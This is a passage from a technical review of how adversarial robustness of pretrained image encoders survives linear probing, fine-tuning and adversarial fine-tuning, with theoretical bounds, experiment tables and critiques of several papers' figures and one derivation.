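The Cauchy-Schwarz step assumes that the features move in the most harmful direction for the head. The earlier image, with a lead of 3 and a weight difference of 2, had a limit of 1.5. If its features move by 4, but at an angle of 80 degrees to the weight difference, the lead changes by only 4 × 2 × cos 80°, or about 1.4, and the answer stays the same.

The embedding attack used to compute the sensitivity score loosens the bound further, because it may move the features in directions that the head ignores. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (2022) similarly notes that keeping the features stable is a stronger requirement than keeping the classification stable.

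The sensitivity score can't show which of several tasks is the most fragile when they use the same images and encoder, because they all get the same score. Nern and colleagues tested four such tasks on dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn shapes. The tasks were to predict a shape's size, angle or position. With the adversarially trained encoder, the score was 2.29 for all four, but the normalised loss gap ranged from 0.02 for position to 0.10 for size.

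Smaller weights in the head tighten the bound on the loss. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, the longest weight row in the CIFAR-10 head on the CIFAR-100 encoder shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. They present this as an argument for such penalties, but it's weaker evidence than it looks, because halving all the weights also reduces the change in the scores without changing any answers. The limit on how far the features can move without changing the answer stays the same too, since both the lead and the weight difference halve. They report losses but no robust accuracies for the penalised heads, so their results don't show whether the penalty prevented any errors.

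### The sensitivity score as a warning

Even with a loose bound, a team might be able to predict low robust accuracy by measuring the score on its own images beforehand. The ImageNet encoder's score was 1.27 on ImageNet, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, and its robust accuracy on the latter two was 16% and 0%. On Intel Image, whose photographs are more like ImageNet's, the score was 2.75 and robust accuracy was 85.3%.

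The score is less useful for small differences. Among the tasks on the CIFAR-100 encoder, CIFAR-10 had the lowest score and the lowest robust accuracy. Fashion-MNIST had twice the score of Intel Image but almost the same robust accuracy.

Part of the problem on CIFAR-10 came from enlarging the pictures to fit the ImageNet encoder. Nern and colleagues repeated the test at three sizes:

| Size of CIFAR-10 pictures | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
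|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| 128 × 128 | 12.7 | 86% | 57% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 64% | 48% |

Going from 256 to 128 pixels lowered the score by only a fifth but more than tripled robust accuracy. At 64 pixels the score was lower still, but robust accuracy fell because the model misclassified many more clean images. The score measures only how stable the features are, so it does not reflect a loss of useful information.

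The score followed robust accuracy more closely when the new images changed gradually. Nern and colleagues used the CIFAR-100 encoder and trained heads on increasingly blurred CIFAR-100 images. As the blur increased, the score rose from 0.835 to 1.195 and robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%. Çağatan and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders that were more vulnerable on ImageNet also tended to be more vulnerable after linear probing on other datasets. This supports the idea that weaknesses persist after transfer, but it doesn't test the score, because they compared the effects of attacks on accuracy.

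Scores from different encoders aren't directly comparable. If one encoder's features are exactly ten times another's, its score is ten times as high, but its head can give the same answers with weights one-tenth the size. If a team fine-tunes an encoder, the theorems still apply, but the score measured before fine-tuning no longer does.

### What an attack cannot prove

Both theorems refer to the largest possible movement of the features, which PGD may not find. If the limit for an image is 1.5 and the strongest attack found moves the features by 1.2, the condition looks satisfied, but another perturbation within the same budget might move them by 1.7. A measured sensitivity score is therefore a lower bound on the true score and cannot prove that an image meets the condition.

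In the experiments, every image that met the condition resisted PGD, but this result has the same weakness because PGD was also used to check the condition. A proof would need a guaranteed upper limit on the movement. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) gets one from a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) get one in *Feature-Space Smoothing* by averaging the features over many noisy copies of the input.

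### A bound for any head

A year before the theorems of Nern and colleagues reached a conference, Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, derived a bound that doesn't require a linear head. Their encoder is probabilistic. For each image it outputs a cloud of possible feature vectors, described by a mean and a spread, and the head works on random samples from that cloud. The bound is

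L_adv ≤ L + (M/√2) · √( E max KL[ p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x + δ) ] )

Here p(z|x) is the cloud for the clean image, p(z|x + δ) is the cloud for the attacked image, and E is the average over images. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. M is the head's largest possible loss on any single input.

When one distribution of feature vectors replaces the other, a head's loss at each vector stays the same, and only the probability of drawing that vector changes. Since the loss is always between 0 and M, the average loss can rise by at most M times the share of probability that moves. Pinsker's inequality limits that share to √(KL/2), which gives the bound.

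The divergence term depends only on the encoder and the images, so a developer can reduce it during pre-training without knowing the downstream task. A plain distance between features would be a worse training goal, because the encoder could reduce it by shrinking all its features, and the head could undo the shrinking with larger weights. Noise prevents this because, if the encoder shrinks the means but not the spread, larger weights in the head also amplify the noise.

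When both clouds have the same spread σ in every direction and the attack moves the mean by a distance d, the loss on that image can rise by at most M · d/(2σ). The loss can never rise by more than M, so the bound is useful only when d is less than 2σ. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the bound becomes infinite, so it gives no guarantee for an ordinary encoder such as DINOv3, which returns one fixed feature vector per image.

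M also has to be finite, but cross-entropy normally has no upper limit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adjusting the head's output so that every class gets a probability of at least e^−M. With M = 3 the minimum is about 5%, so the minimums for a ten-class task add up to about half of the probability. A task with 1,000 classes needs an M of at least 6.9, which makes the bound looser.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by adding the divergence term to SimCLR and including the attacked images in SimCLR's own loss. With a head trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 42.6%, compared with 40.3% for RoCL, an earlier method that also attacks SimCLR during pre-training, and 0.6% for ordinary SimCLR. Clean accuracy fell from 91.3% with ordinary SimCLR to 82.3%. The gain over RoCL is modest. The paper reports accuracies but not the value of the bound, so the experiment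 supports the training goal more than it tests how tight the guarantee is.

### Later bounds and the choice of head

Several later results link the downstream loss to *contrastive learning*, a form of self-supervised training that makes the features of two versions of an image more similar and those of different images less similar. *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) bounds the downstream loss under attack by the encoder's contrastive loss under attack. *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning* (2023) gives a bound much like that of Nguyen and colleagues, made up of the clean loss and the difference between the distributions of clean and attacked features.

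Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?*, proved a version for ordinary encoders and for any head whose loss changes at a limited rate as the features change. If K is that rate, their bound is

L_adv − L ≤ K √( 2 − 2τ ( ln(N + 1) − L_con ) )

L_con is the contrastive loss under attack, N is the number of other images in each comparison, and τ is the temperature, a setting of the loss. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and the expression under the root has the same form. A low contrastive loss means the attacked features still point in nearly the same direction as the clean ones. The bound covers non-linear heads, but K depends on the head, so a developer can't calculate the full bound in advance.

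Liu and colleagues also show that a different training goal, reconstructing each image to remove the perturbation, can fail. They construct a case in which the reconstruction of an attacked image is almost identical to the clean original, yet the classifier that receives it still has a large loss. This is possible because a tiny remaining difference in the pixels can itself be an adversarial perturbation.

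The encoder also limits the safety margin any head can achieve. *CANDOR* (2026), which studies frozen encoders for medical images, proves that a head with rate limit K can separate two images with a margin of m on each side only if their features are at least 2m/K apart. If two X-rays with opposite labels have features 0.2 apart and K is 1, the margin can't exceed 0.1. The result doesn't apply to a head that combines several encoders.

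Within these limits, the choice of head can greatly affect robustness. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) compared several heads on the same frozen features. Heads that choose the class of the nearest stored reference vector were more robust than linear heads under PGD at moderate and large budgets. Training the encoder to limit how far its features move improved the linear heads only on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. A sensitivity score does not depend on the head, so it would not reflect the difference between these heads.

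### Testing movement and margin separately

The condition on single predictions suggests two ways to make a model more robust. A developer can reduce how far an attack moves the features, or the downstream team can increase the distance to the decision boundary. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, 2026) tests both on three speech encoders and four tasks, including keyword recognition and speaker identification. The attacker could add noise whose ℓ2 norm was up to about 3% of the recording's.

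In these systems, the head receives a weighted average of the features from all encoder layers, with weights learned separately for each task. Mousavi and colleagues extended the theory to this case. A weighted average can't move further than the layer that moves most, so limiting the movement in every layer limits it for any weights a later task learns. If only the last layer's movement is limited, the features from the other layers can still move.

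The experiments support this. With heads trained on clean recordings, training all the layers to be stable raised robust accuracy by an average of 46.4 percentage points over an ordinary encoder. This was 21.7 points better than training only the last layer. Increasing the distance to the boundary added another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points.

Mousavi and colleagues also removed the part of the training that kept the clean features close to those of the original encoder. The features moved 93% less than in the ordinary encoder, but robust accuracy was 30.3 points lower than with the full training, and clean accuracy fell by 18.7 points. Low movement helps only if the features of different classes remain far enough apart, because an encoder that returned the same vector for every recording would have a perfect sensitivity score of zero but be useless.

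### A proof that robustness can transfer

The bounds so far limit the damage from an attack but don't show that good robustness is achievable on a new task. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that it is achievable in a simplified setting. The model is a transformer with a simpler, linear form of attention. It receives some clean, labelled examples of a new task and then classifies an attacked input, without any change to its weights.

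Each task has two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier for clean inputs weights the input features by Σ⁻¹μ. The best classifier under attack weights them by (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where I is the identity matrix and τ grows with the attack budget.

Suppose the first measurement has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The clean classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10, because the second varies so little. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.35 can easily reverse the second measurement's sign. At that budget, τ is about 0.5 and the robust weights are about 0.67 and 0.20, so the robust classifier relies mostly on the first measurement.

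Kumano proves that an adversarially pre-trained transformer with enough layers can learn the robust weighting for a new task from clean examples alone. As the number of examples grows, its error under attack approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve. A transformer with standard pre-training can't reach that error, even with unlimited data. The adversarially pre-trained transformer may have lower clean accuracy, and it needs more examples to get equally close to its own best possible error.

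However, the new tasks are very similar to the old ones. They all share the same μ and Σ, and differ only by a random rotation of the measurements. The model can therefore learn during pre-training which kinds of measurement an attacker can exploit, and this remains true for every later task. A hospital that adapts an encoder trained on everyday photographs to chest X-rays cannot rely on this, because the fragile features in X-rays may be quite different.

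## Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning

Suppose the hospital downloads an adversarially trained encoder and adapts it to X-rays using only clean images. This saves compute because adaptation doesn't require generating attacks, but the finished model may have lost most of the encoder's robustness.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2020) were among the first to study adversarial robustness after transfer, in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*. Nern and colleagues credit them with observing that robust predictions depend on robust features, and with running early tests of linear heads on frozen robust encoders.

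In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues found that robust models often do transfer better, but "better" here means higher clean accuracy on the new task. An encoder can improve a downstream model's clean accuracy and still leave it open to attack.

### Robust pre-training without labels

Two well-known methods of robust pre-training replace the missing labels with a contrastive loss. Jiang, Chen and colleagues introduced adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) in 2020, and Fan, Liu and colleagues followed with AdvCL in 2021. Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*, give the general form of both. Training repeats these steps:

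1. Make two altered views of an image, for example by cropping it in two ways, and compute a feature vector for each.
2. Compute the contrastive loss of these vectors against those of other images.
3. Search for a perturbation of the image, within the budget, that makes this loss as large as possible.
4. Update the encoder to lower the loss over the two views and the perturbed image together.

For two views i and j of one image, the loss is

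L = − log( exp(s_ij / t) / ( exp(s_ij / t) + Σ_k exp(s_ik / t) ) )

where s is the similarity of two vectors, k runs over the other images in the batch, and t is the temperature. Suppose there is only one other image and t is 0.5. If the two views have a similarity of 0.9 and the other image has a similarity of 0.1, the loss is 0.18. A perturbation that changes these similarities to 0.3 and 0.5 raises it to 0.91. The attacker has made the image look more like a different image than like itself, without using any labels.

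ACL and AdvCL differ in the details of the loss, which AdvCL, for instance, averages over the pairs of versions. Later methods made larger changes. DynACL gradually weakens the image alterations during training. DecoupledACL trains an ordinary encoder, then trains a second one to give features similar to the first's on clean images and to keep them stable under attack. This takes about 100 passes through the data with adversarial examples instead of 1,000. TARO changes the rule for choosing the attack's target. DAQ-SDP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds stronger image alterations and also perturbs the encoder's weights.

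Zhang and colleagues compared these later methods with linear heads for CIFAR-10 on 34-layer networks. The budget was 8/255.

| Method | Encoder's training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynACL with an added penalty (AIR) | CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 51.1% | 47.6% |
| TARO | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | 53.4% | 45.7% |
| DecoupledACL | CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 56.9% | 48.0% |
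| DAQ-SDP | CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 58.6% | 49.2% |
| TARO | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 24.0% | not reported |
| DecoupledACL | CIFAR-100 | 55.0% | 25.8% | not reported |
| DAQ-SDP | CIFAR-100 | 57.7% | 26.8% | not reported |

Most published results for this family resemble the upper four rows, where the encoder was pre-trained on the images of the "new" task without their labels. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was less than half as high when the encoder was trained on CIFAR-100 instead. The DAQ-SDP encoder had 33.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 itself but did worse on CIFAR-10, even though choosing among ten classes is easier than choosing among 100. In the upper half of the table, its robust accuracy was nine points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the PGD figures in the lower half are probably too high as well.

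### Freezing or training a robust encoder

Nern and colleagues also took the two adversarially trained encoders from their tests of the theorems and adapted each to clean images in three ways. The ImageNet encoder comes from Salman and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Encoder's training data and budget | New task | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
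|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% | 95% / 36% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
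| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

Full fine-tuning gave higher clean accuracy than linear probing in all six cases, but it severely reduced robustness with the CIFAR-100 encoder. On CIFAR-10, that model gained 23 points of clean accuracy and lost nearly all its robustness.

Training the head first did not reliably help. It should have prevented much of the damage if the random head were the main cause, but on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy fell even lower, to 1.4%. On Intel Image, robust accuracy rose from 7.5% to 27.1%. (The paper's appendix gives this difference as 10%, which doesn't match its table.) But the models with a trained head also received half as many passes of full fine-tuning, so the gain may have come from their encoders having less time to change.

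The attack was also fairly weak. Nern and colleagues chose the step size that moved the features furthest, which may not be the best one for changing the model's predictions. They did not run AutoAttack on these models. A stronger attack could only lower the results, so the near-zero ones are convincing but the higher ones are less certain.

### Why the order reverses

With the ImageNet encoder, full fine-tuning produced more robust models than linear probing on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The attacker's budget for these models was 1/255, eight times smaller than for the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 models, so the tenfold difference in robustness cannot be attributed to the choice of pre-training dataset alone. The paper gives no results at 1/255 for the fine-tuned CIFAR-100 models.

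The smaller budget helps explain why the fine-tuned ImageNet models kept so much accuracy, but the frozen models had the same budget and did badly, partly because the small pictures had to be enlarged. The photographs in Intel Image start at 150 by 150 pixels, so they need much less enlargement, and the two methods were almost equal on them, at 85.3% and 85.8%.

With CIFAR-10 images enlarged only to 128 by 128, linear probing had kept 57% robust accuracy, more than either fine-tuned model reached at 256 by 256. But Nern and colleagues did not repeat fine-tuning at the smaller size, so their results don't show which method would be more robust there.

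Fine-tuning also changed the sensitivity score, which measures how far an attack moves the features. On Fashion-MNIST with the ImageNet encoder, the score fell from 53.2 to 9.0. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 encoder, it rose from 0.98 to 8.9. A plausible explanation is that clean training shifts the encoder towards features that suit the new pictures and are moderately fragile. This would improve robustness where the original features were very unstable on those pictures and reduce it where they were stable.

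The explanation is incomplete, because the score does not account for how the features align with the head. With the ImageNet encoder on CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning lowered the score only from 15.7 to 12.6, yet robust accuracy more than doubled. Attacks raised the average loss by 4.39 for the fine-tuned model and by 4.14 for the frozen one. The fine-tuned model made fewer mistakes but was probably more confident in them. The encoders also differed in architecture, probing learning rate, batch size and training length, so the experiment can't isolate one cause.

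It also has no ordinary encoder for comparison. A fine-tuned model might keep some accuracy at 1/255 without any robust pre-training, in which case the 38.4% on CIFAR-10 would overstate how much robustness had transferred.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 231 models from a mid-sized vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million ImageNet images without adversarial training. They used full fine-tuning, linear probing and five parameter-efficient methods. On five of their datasets, they measured robust accuracy under 15-step PGD at a budget of 1/255, repeatedly during training and again at the end.

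This schedule revealed a change that a single final test would miss. On Caltech-256, a set of 30,607 photographs in 256 classes, four of the methods (full fine-tuning, LoRA, adapters and BitFit, which trains only the constants added in each layer) reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Their robust accuracy peaked near 25% at around step 400 and then fell to about 10%.

Some of the early rise in robust accuracy occurs because a model with a new, random head classifies almost nothing correctly. Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, so both start near zero. The later fall is more informative, because the model loses robustness while its clean accuracy is rising or holding steady. Li and colleagues attribute this to fragile features in the downstream images, which help with clean accuracy but are easy for an attacker to change. They did not measure which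 features the models used, so this is an interpretation.

A team could stop fine-tuning earlier, but it would have to run attacks on held-out images during training to find when robustness peaks, and it would lose some clean accuracy. Even at the peak, the attack fooled the model on about three-quarters of the photographs with a change of at most one brightness level.

To compare methods across all of training, Li and colleagues plotted clean against robust accuracy at every measurement and kept only the points that no other point beat on both measures. A larger area under the curve through these points means that a method offers better combinations of clean and robust accuracy. The table shows four of the seven methods. Compacter is a compressed form of adapter. CUB-200 covers 200 bird species, and Stanford Dogs covers 120 dog breeds.

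| Area under the curve | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The paper recommends BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for harder ones. The advice for simple tasks is well supported, but on the harder ones Compacter leads BitFit by just 0.01, and the table doesn't report variation between runs. BitFit therefore looks like a reasonable choice for all five datasets. The paper's text also says that Compacter beat the average by 57.5% on Caltech-256 and by 24% on Stanford Dogs, but the table implies that these two figures are swapped. BitFit's figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 seem to be swapped too.

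Linear probing did poorly in Li and colleagues' experiments, although it preserved the most robustness with Nern and colleagues' CIFAR-100 encoder. The two results are compatible because linear probing freezes the encoder, which preserves whatever robustness it already has, and an ordinary encoder has little. Li and colleagues leave adversarially trained encoders for future work, so their ranking of the parameter-efficient methods may not apply to a hospital that starts with a robust encoder.

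### An error in the toy model

Li and colleagues also use a small mathematical model to argue that changing more weights makes a classifier more fragile. The correct answer y is either 1 or −1. There are d features that are weakly related to it, each following a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. The pre-trained classifier gives each feature a weight of 1/d, and fine-tuning adds another 1/d to k of them. The score is

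score = (1/d) · (sum of all d features) + (1/d) · (sum of the k updated features)

and the classifier answers 1 if the score is positive. When y is 1, the mean score is η(d + k)/d. The paper gives the variance as (d + k)/d², which would be correct if the two sums contained different features. But the k updated features occur in both. Each of them has a total weight of 2/d and contributes 4/d² to the variance, while each of the other d − k features contributes 1/d². The variance is therefore

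( 4k + (d − k) ) / d² = (d + 3k) / d²

For 99% accuracy, the mean score has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations above zero. This sets a minimum for η, the strength of the features:

Paper: η ≥ 2.33 / √(d + k)

Corrected: η ≥ 2.33 · √(d + 3k) / (d + k)

With 100 features and no fine-tuning, the paper's formula and the corrected formula both give a minimum of 0.233. With full fine-tuning, where k equals d, the paper's formula gives 0.165, but the corrected formula still gives 0.233. Li and colleagues conclude from the lower value that full fine-tuning lets a model reach high accuracy with weaker features, which an attacker can change more easily.

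When k equals d, fine-tuning doubles every weight, so every score doubles and none changes sign. The classifier therefore gives the same answer as before to every input, attacked or not. For smaller values of k, the corrected minimum is higher than without fine-tuning, but by at most 6%, so the small effect that remains is in the opposite direction from the paper's claim.

The model also includes one robust feature, strongly related to the answer, but the classifier gives it zero weight both before and after fine-tuning. The model therefore can't show a classifier shifting from robust features to fragile ones, the process Li and colleagues want to explain. Their measurements don't depend on the derivation, so the rise and fall on Caltech-256 is still valid.

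### Adapting the input instead of the encoder

If fine-tuning damages a robust encoder, a team can freeze the whole pre-trained network and change its input instead. *Visual prompting* learns a pattern of pixels and adds it to every image. The original classes stand in for the new ones. For example, a particular ImageNet class might represent a type of farmland.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Visual Prompting*, learned visual prompts from clean images for ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet models. Prompts on the ordinary models had no useful robustness, while those on the robust models had some. However, accuracy was often very low. With a robust 50-layer network and their better class-matching method, clean accuracy was 58.1% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and 11.5% on CIFAR-100.

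The paper measures robustness only on images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so its figures are much higher than the model's accuracy on all images under attack. For CIFAR-100 it reports 60.8%, but the model classified only 11.5% of images correctly before the attack, so its accuracy on all images under attack was 7.0%. For EuroSAT the same calculation gives 27.5%. The attack was the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which is weaker than PGD. The results are some evidence that robustness can carry over through a frozen network, but the method would need much better accuracy to be useful in a hospital.

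### Keeping the original features with clean data

A team can also train the whole encoder while discouraging it from drifting away from the robust original. Shafahi and colleagues proposed a version of *learning without forgetting*, a technique for teaching a network a new task without losing an old one. According to Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, it adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

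L_total = L( W g(x), y ) + λ · distance( g(x), g₀(x) )

Here g₀ is a frozen copy of the robust encoder, g is the encoder in training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is zero, this is ordinary full fine-tuning. If λ is very large, the features can hardly change on the training images, so the result resembles linear probing.

The method uses only clean images, which limits what it can promise. By the triangle inequality, the movement of the new encoder's features under attack satisfies

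‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x + δ)‖ + ‖g₀(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖ + ‖g₀(x) − g(x)‖

The penalty keeps the last term small, at least on the training images, and robust pre-training keeps the middle term small. Training does not directly control the first term on the right, the difference between the two encoders on the attacked image. Two encoders can agree closely on every clean image and still disagree on images that differ from the clean ones by a few brightness levels. Starting from the robust weights makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

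Pogoncheff and Beyeler's method, BIRD, relaxes the penalty. A robust network acts as a frozen teacher for a student that has already learned the new task. For each batch of clean images, training rewards the student for matching the teacher's pattern of similarities between the images. The individual features don't have to match, so the two networks can have different sizes and architectures. In one test the student was 25 times larger than its teacher.

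Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested BIRD on corrupted images but not on adversarial attacks. Their teachers had trained on 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur. The figures below are for an 18-layer student on CIFAR-100 with a CIFAR-10 teacher. Overall accuracy covers clean images and four kinds of corruption that were new to the teacher.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
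| No transfer | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Linear probing on the robust network | 16.9% | 19.1% |
| Full fine-tuning of the robust network | 52.0% | 76.2% |
| Learning without forgetting | 55.4% | 76.0% |
| BIRD | 57.4% | 73.9% |

Full fine-tuning eliminated the benefit of the robust starting point. Linear probing also failed, because features that separate ten classes were not enough to separate 100. Learning without forgetting raised overall accuracy by 3.4 points without reducing accuracy on clean images. BIRD raised overall accuracy by 5.4 points but reduced accuracy on clean images by 2.1 points.

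According to the paper's abstract, BIRD improves robust accuracy by up to 16% over the next strongest method, but its largest lead in the main results is 2.84 percentage points. The 16% may refer to BIRD's lead on another measure, the share of the gap between an ordinary student and one trained directly on corrupted images that a method closes. In transfer from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, BIRD closed 32.6% of that gap on average, compared with 16.2% for learning without forgetting.

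DINOv2 showed that a model can resist corruption and still fail under attack. Li and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar image styles, such as sketches and paintings. Accuracy levelled off instead of falling sharply after a peak, and full fine-tuning did best of the seven methods. It is still unknown whether BIRD protects a model from PGD. The triangle inequality gives a reason to doubt it, because BIRD also compares the two networks only on clean images.

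## Experiments with adversarial fine-tuning

A team with enough compute can train on adversarial examples while adapting the encoder to a new task. This training adds robustness, so the team may not need to start from a robust encoder, but experiments disagree on this. Starting from a robust encoder matters a great deal when most of the encoder stays frozen. It seems to matter less when the team trains every weight for long enough, although that depends on the perturbation budget and the loss.

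### Two losses

In the classic form of adversarial training, the model learns only from attacked images. If x′ is the attacked version of image x, p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities and CE is the cross-entropy, the loss is

L_classic = CE( p(x′), y )

TRADES, a loss from 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

L_TRADES = CE( p(x), y ) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the probabilities for clean and attacked images, without using the label. β sets the balance between the two terms.

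Suppose there are two classes, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 90% on the clean image and 60% on the attacked image. Another model gives it 60% on both. The classic loss is 0.51 for both models because it depends only on the attacked image. With β = 1, the TRADES loss is 0.33 for the first model and 0.51 for the second, so training favours the first. If β is above about 1.8, training favours the second model, which is less confident on the clean image but whose prediction doesn't change under attack.

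### The case for a robust encoder

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and robust encoders under six methods of adversarial fine-tuning. Both kinds were pre-trained on ImageNet, the robust ones with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Fine-tuning used the classic adversarial training loss with seven PGD steps at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under ten-step PGD for a mid-sized vision transformer. Prompt tuning here adds a few trained vectors to the input of each layer.

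| Trained weights | CIFAR-10, ordinary encoder | CIFAR-10, robust encoder | Caltech-256, ordinary encoder | Caltech-256, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.5% | 51.6% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Adapters | 29.1% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 46.5% |
| LoRA | 47.7% | 56.3% | 1.1% | 45.2% |
| Constants in each layer | 31.2% | 52.9% | 16.1% | 47.2% |
| Prompt tuning | 31.4% | 54.3% | 9.9% | 46.8% |
| Head only | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 48.2% |

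Adversarially training a head on a frozen ordinary encoder adds almost no robustness, because the attacker can still move the encoder's features as far as before. Making small additions to the encoder improves robustness on CIFAR-10, but not by much on Caltech-256.

Full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 is the exception, with a gap of only 1.1 points. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while Hua and colleagues had 57 per class for Caltech-256, so the model may have had enough data to learn robust features from scratch. The gap was larger with a Swin transformer (51.8% against 59.1%).

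More pre-training data didn't make up for the lack of robust pre-training. With full fine-tuning, an encoder from CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, reached 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on Caltech-256, both lower than the ordinary ImageNet encoder's results.

### Training the head first

Robustness in the finished model can come from the encoder or from the downstream training. To separate the two, Hua and colleagues also adapted the robust encoders on clean images. On Caltech-256, a Swin model with a frozen encoder and a trained head had 47.1% robust accuracy after clean training and 54.5% after adversarial training. With full fine-tuning, the figures were 0.2% and 49.1%. Full fine-tuning on clean images had therefore destroyed the encoder's robustness, and full fine-tuning on adversarial images had to rebuild nearly all of it.

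Their *robust linear initialization* tries to keep the inherited robustness:

1. Freeze the robust encoder and train only the head, on adversarial examples.
2. Continue adversarial training from that head, now updating the encoder or the small additions to it.

The adapters or LoRA matrices start at zero, so they leave the features unchanged at the beginning of the second step. Across five datasets, full fine-tuning of the Swin model averaged 40.0% robust accuracy with a random head and 46.3% with this initialization. Clean accuracy rose from 76.3% to 84.0%.

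Most of the average gain in robustness came from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose by 20.8 points. The average gain on the other four datasets was 2.6 points. On Stanford Dogs, the second step had almost no effect. Robust accuracy was 45.45% after the first step and 45.57% after both, while clean accuracy stayed at 91.55% and the AutoAttack results were identical.

Stanford Dogs is an unusually easy test of transfer. Its photographs come from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include most of the same breeds, so the robust encoder had probably been trained on many of the test images. A gain of 20 points on this dataset is therefore not a good reason to expect the same gain on hospital X-rays.

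A version that needs less compute trains the first head on clean images. Full fine-tuning from that head reached 52.9% on Caltech-256, compared with 49.1% from a random head and 55.4% from an adversarially trained one. The clean head therefore gave more than half the benefit of the adversarially trained head.

Hua and colleagues also report that clean accuracy can predict when training only the head will work. On datasets where linear probing came close to full fine-tuning in clean accuracy, it also came close to or beat full fine-tuning in robust accuracy after adversarial training. The correlation was 0.90, but they calculated it from every pairing of 51 models, so the points are not independent, and they represent only five datasets.

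### TWINS and AutoLoRa

TWINS and AutoLoRa, two earlier methods, also try to preserve the encoder's robustness during adversarial fine-tuning. TWINS runs two networks that share weights. One normalises its features with the frozen means and variances from pre-training, and the other uses those of the downstream images. The shared weights have to work with both, which discourages them from drifting far from the robust pre-trained weights.

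AutoLoRa uses a separate LoRA branch for clean images because clean and adversarial images can pull the same weights in opposite directions.

In the comparison by Hua and colleagues, average robust accuracy was 36.4% for TWINS, 39.3% for AutoLoRa and 46.3% for full fine-tuning with robust linear initialization. But the TWINS and AutoLoRa figures come from the original papers on those methods, which used the older ResNet-50 architecture, while the 46.3% comes from a Swin model. The Swin model reached 40.0% with a randomly initialized head and no special method, so some of the lead probably comes from the architecture.

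### One attack step or seven

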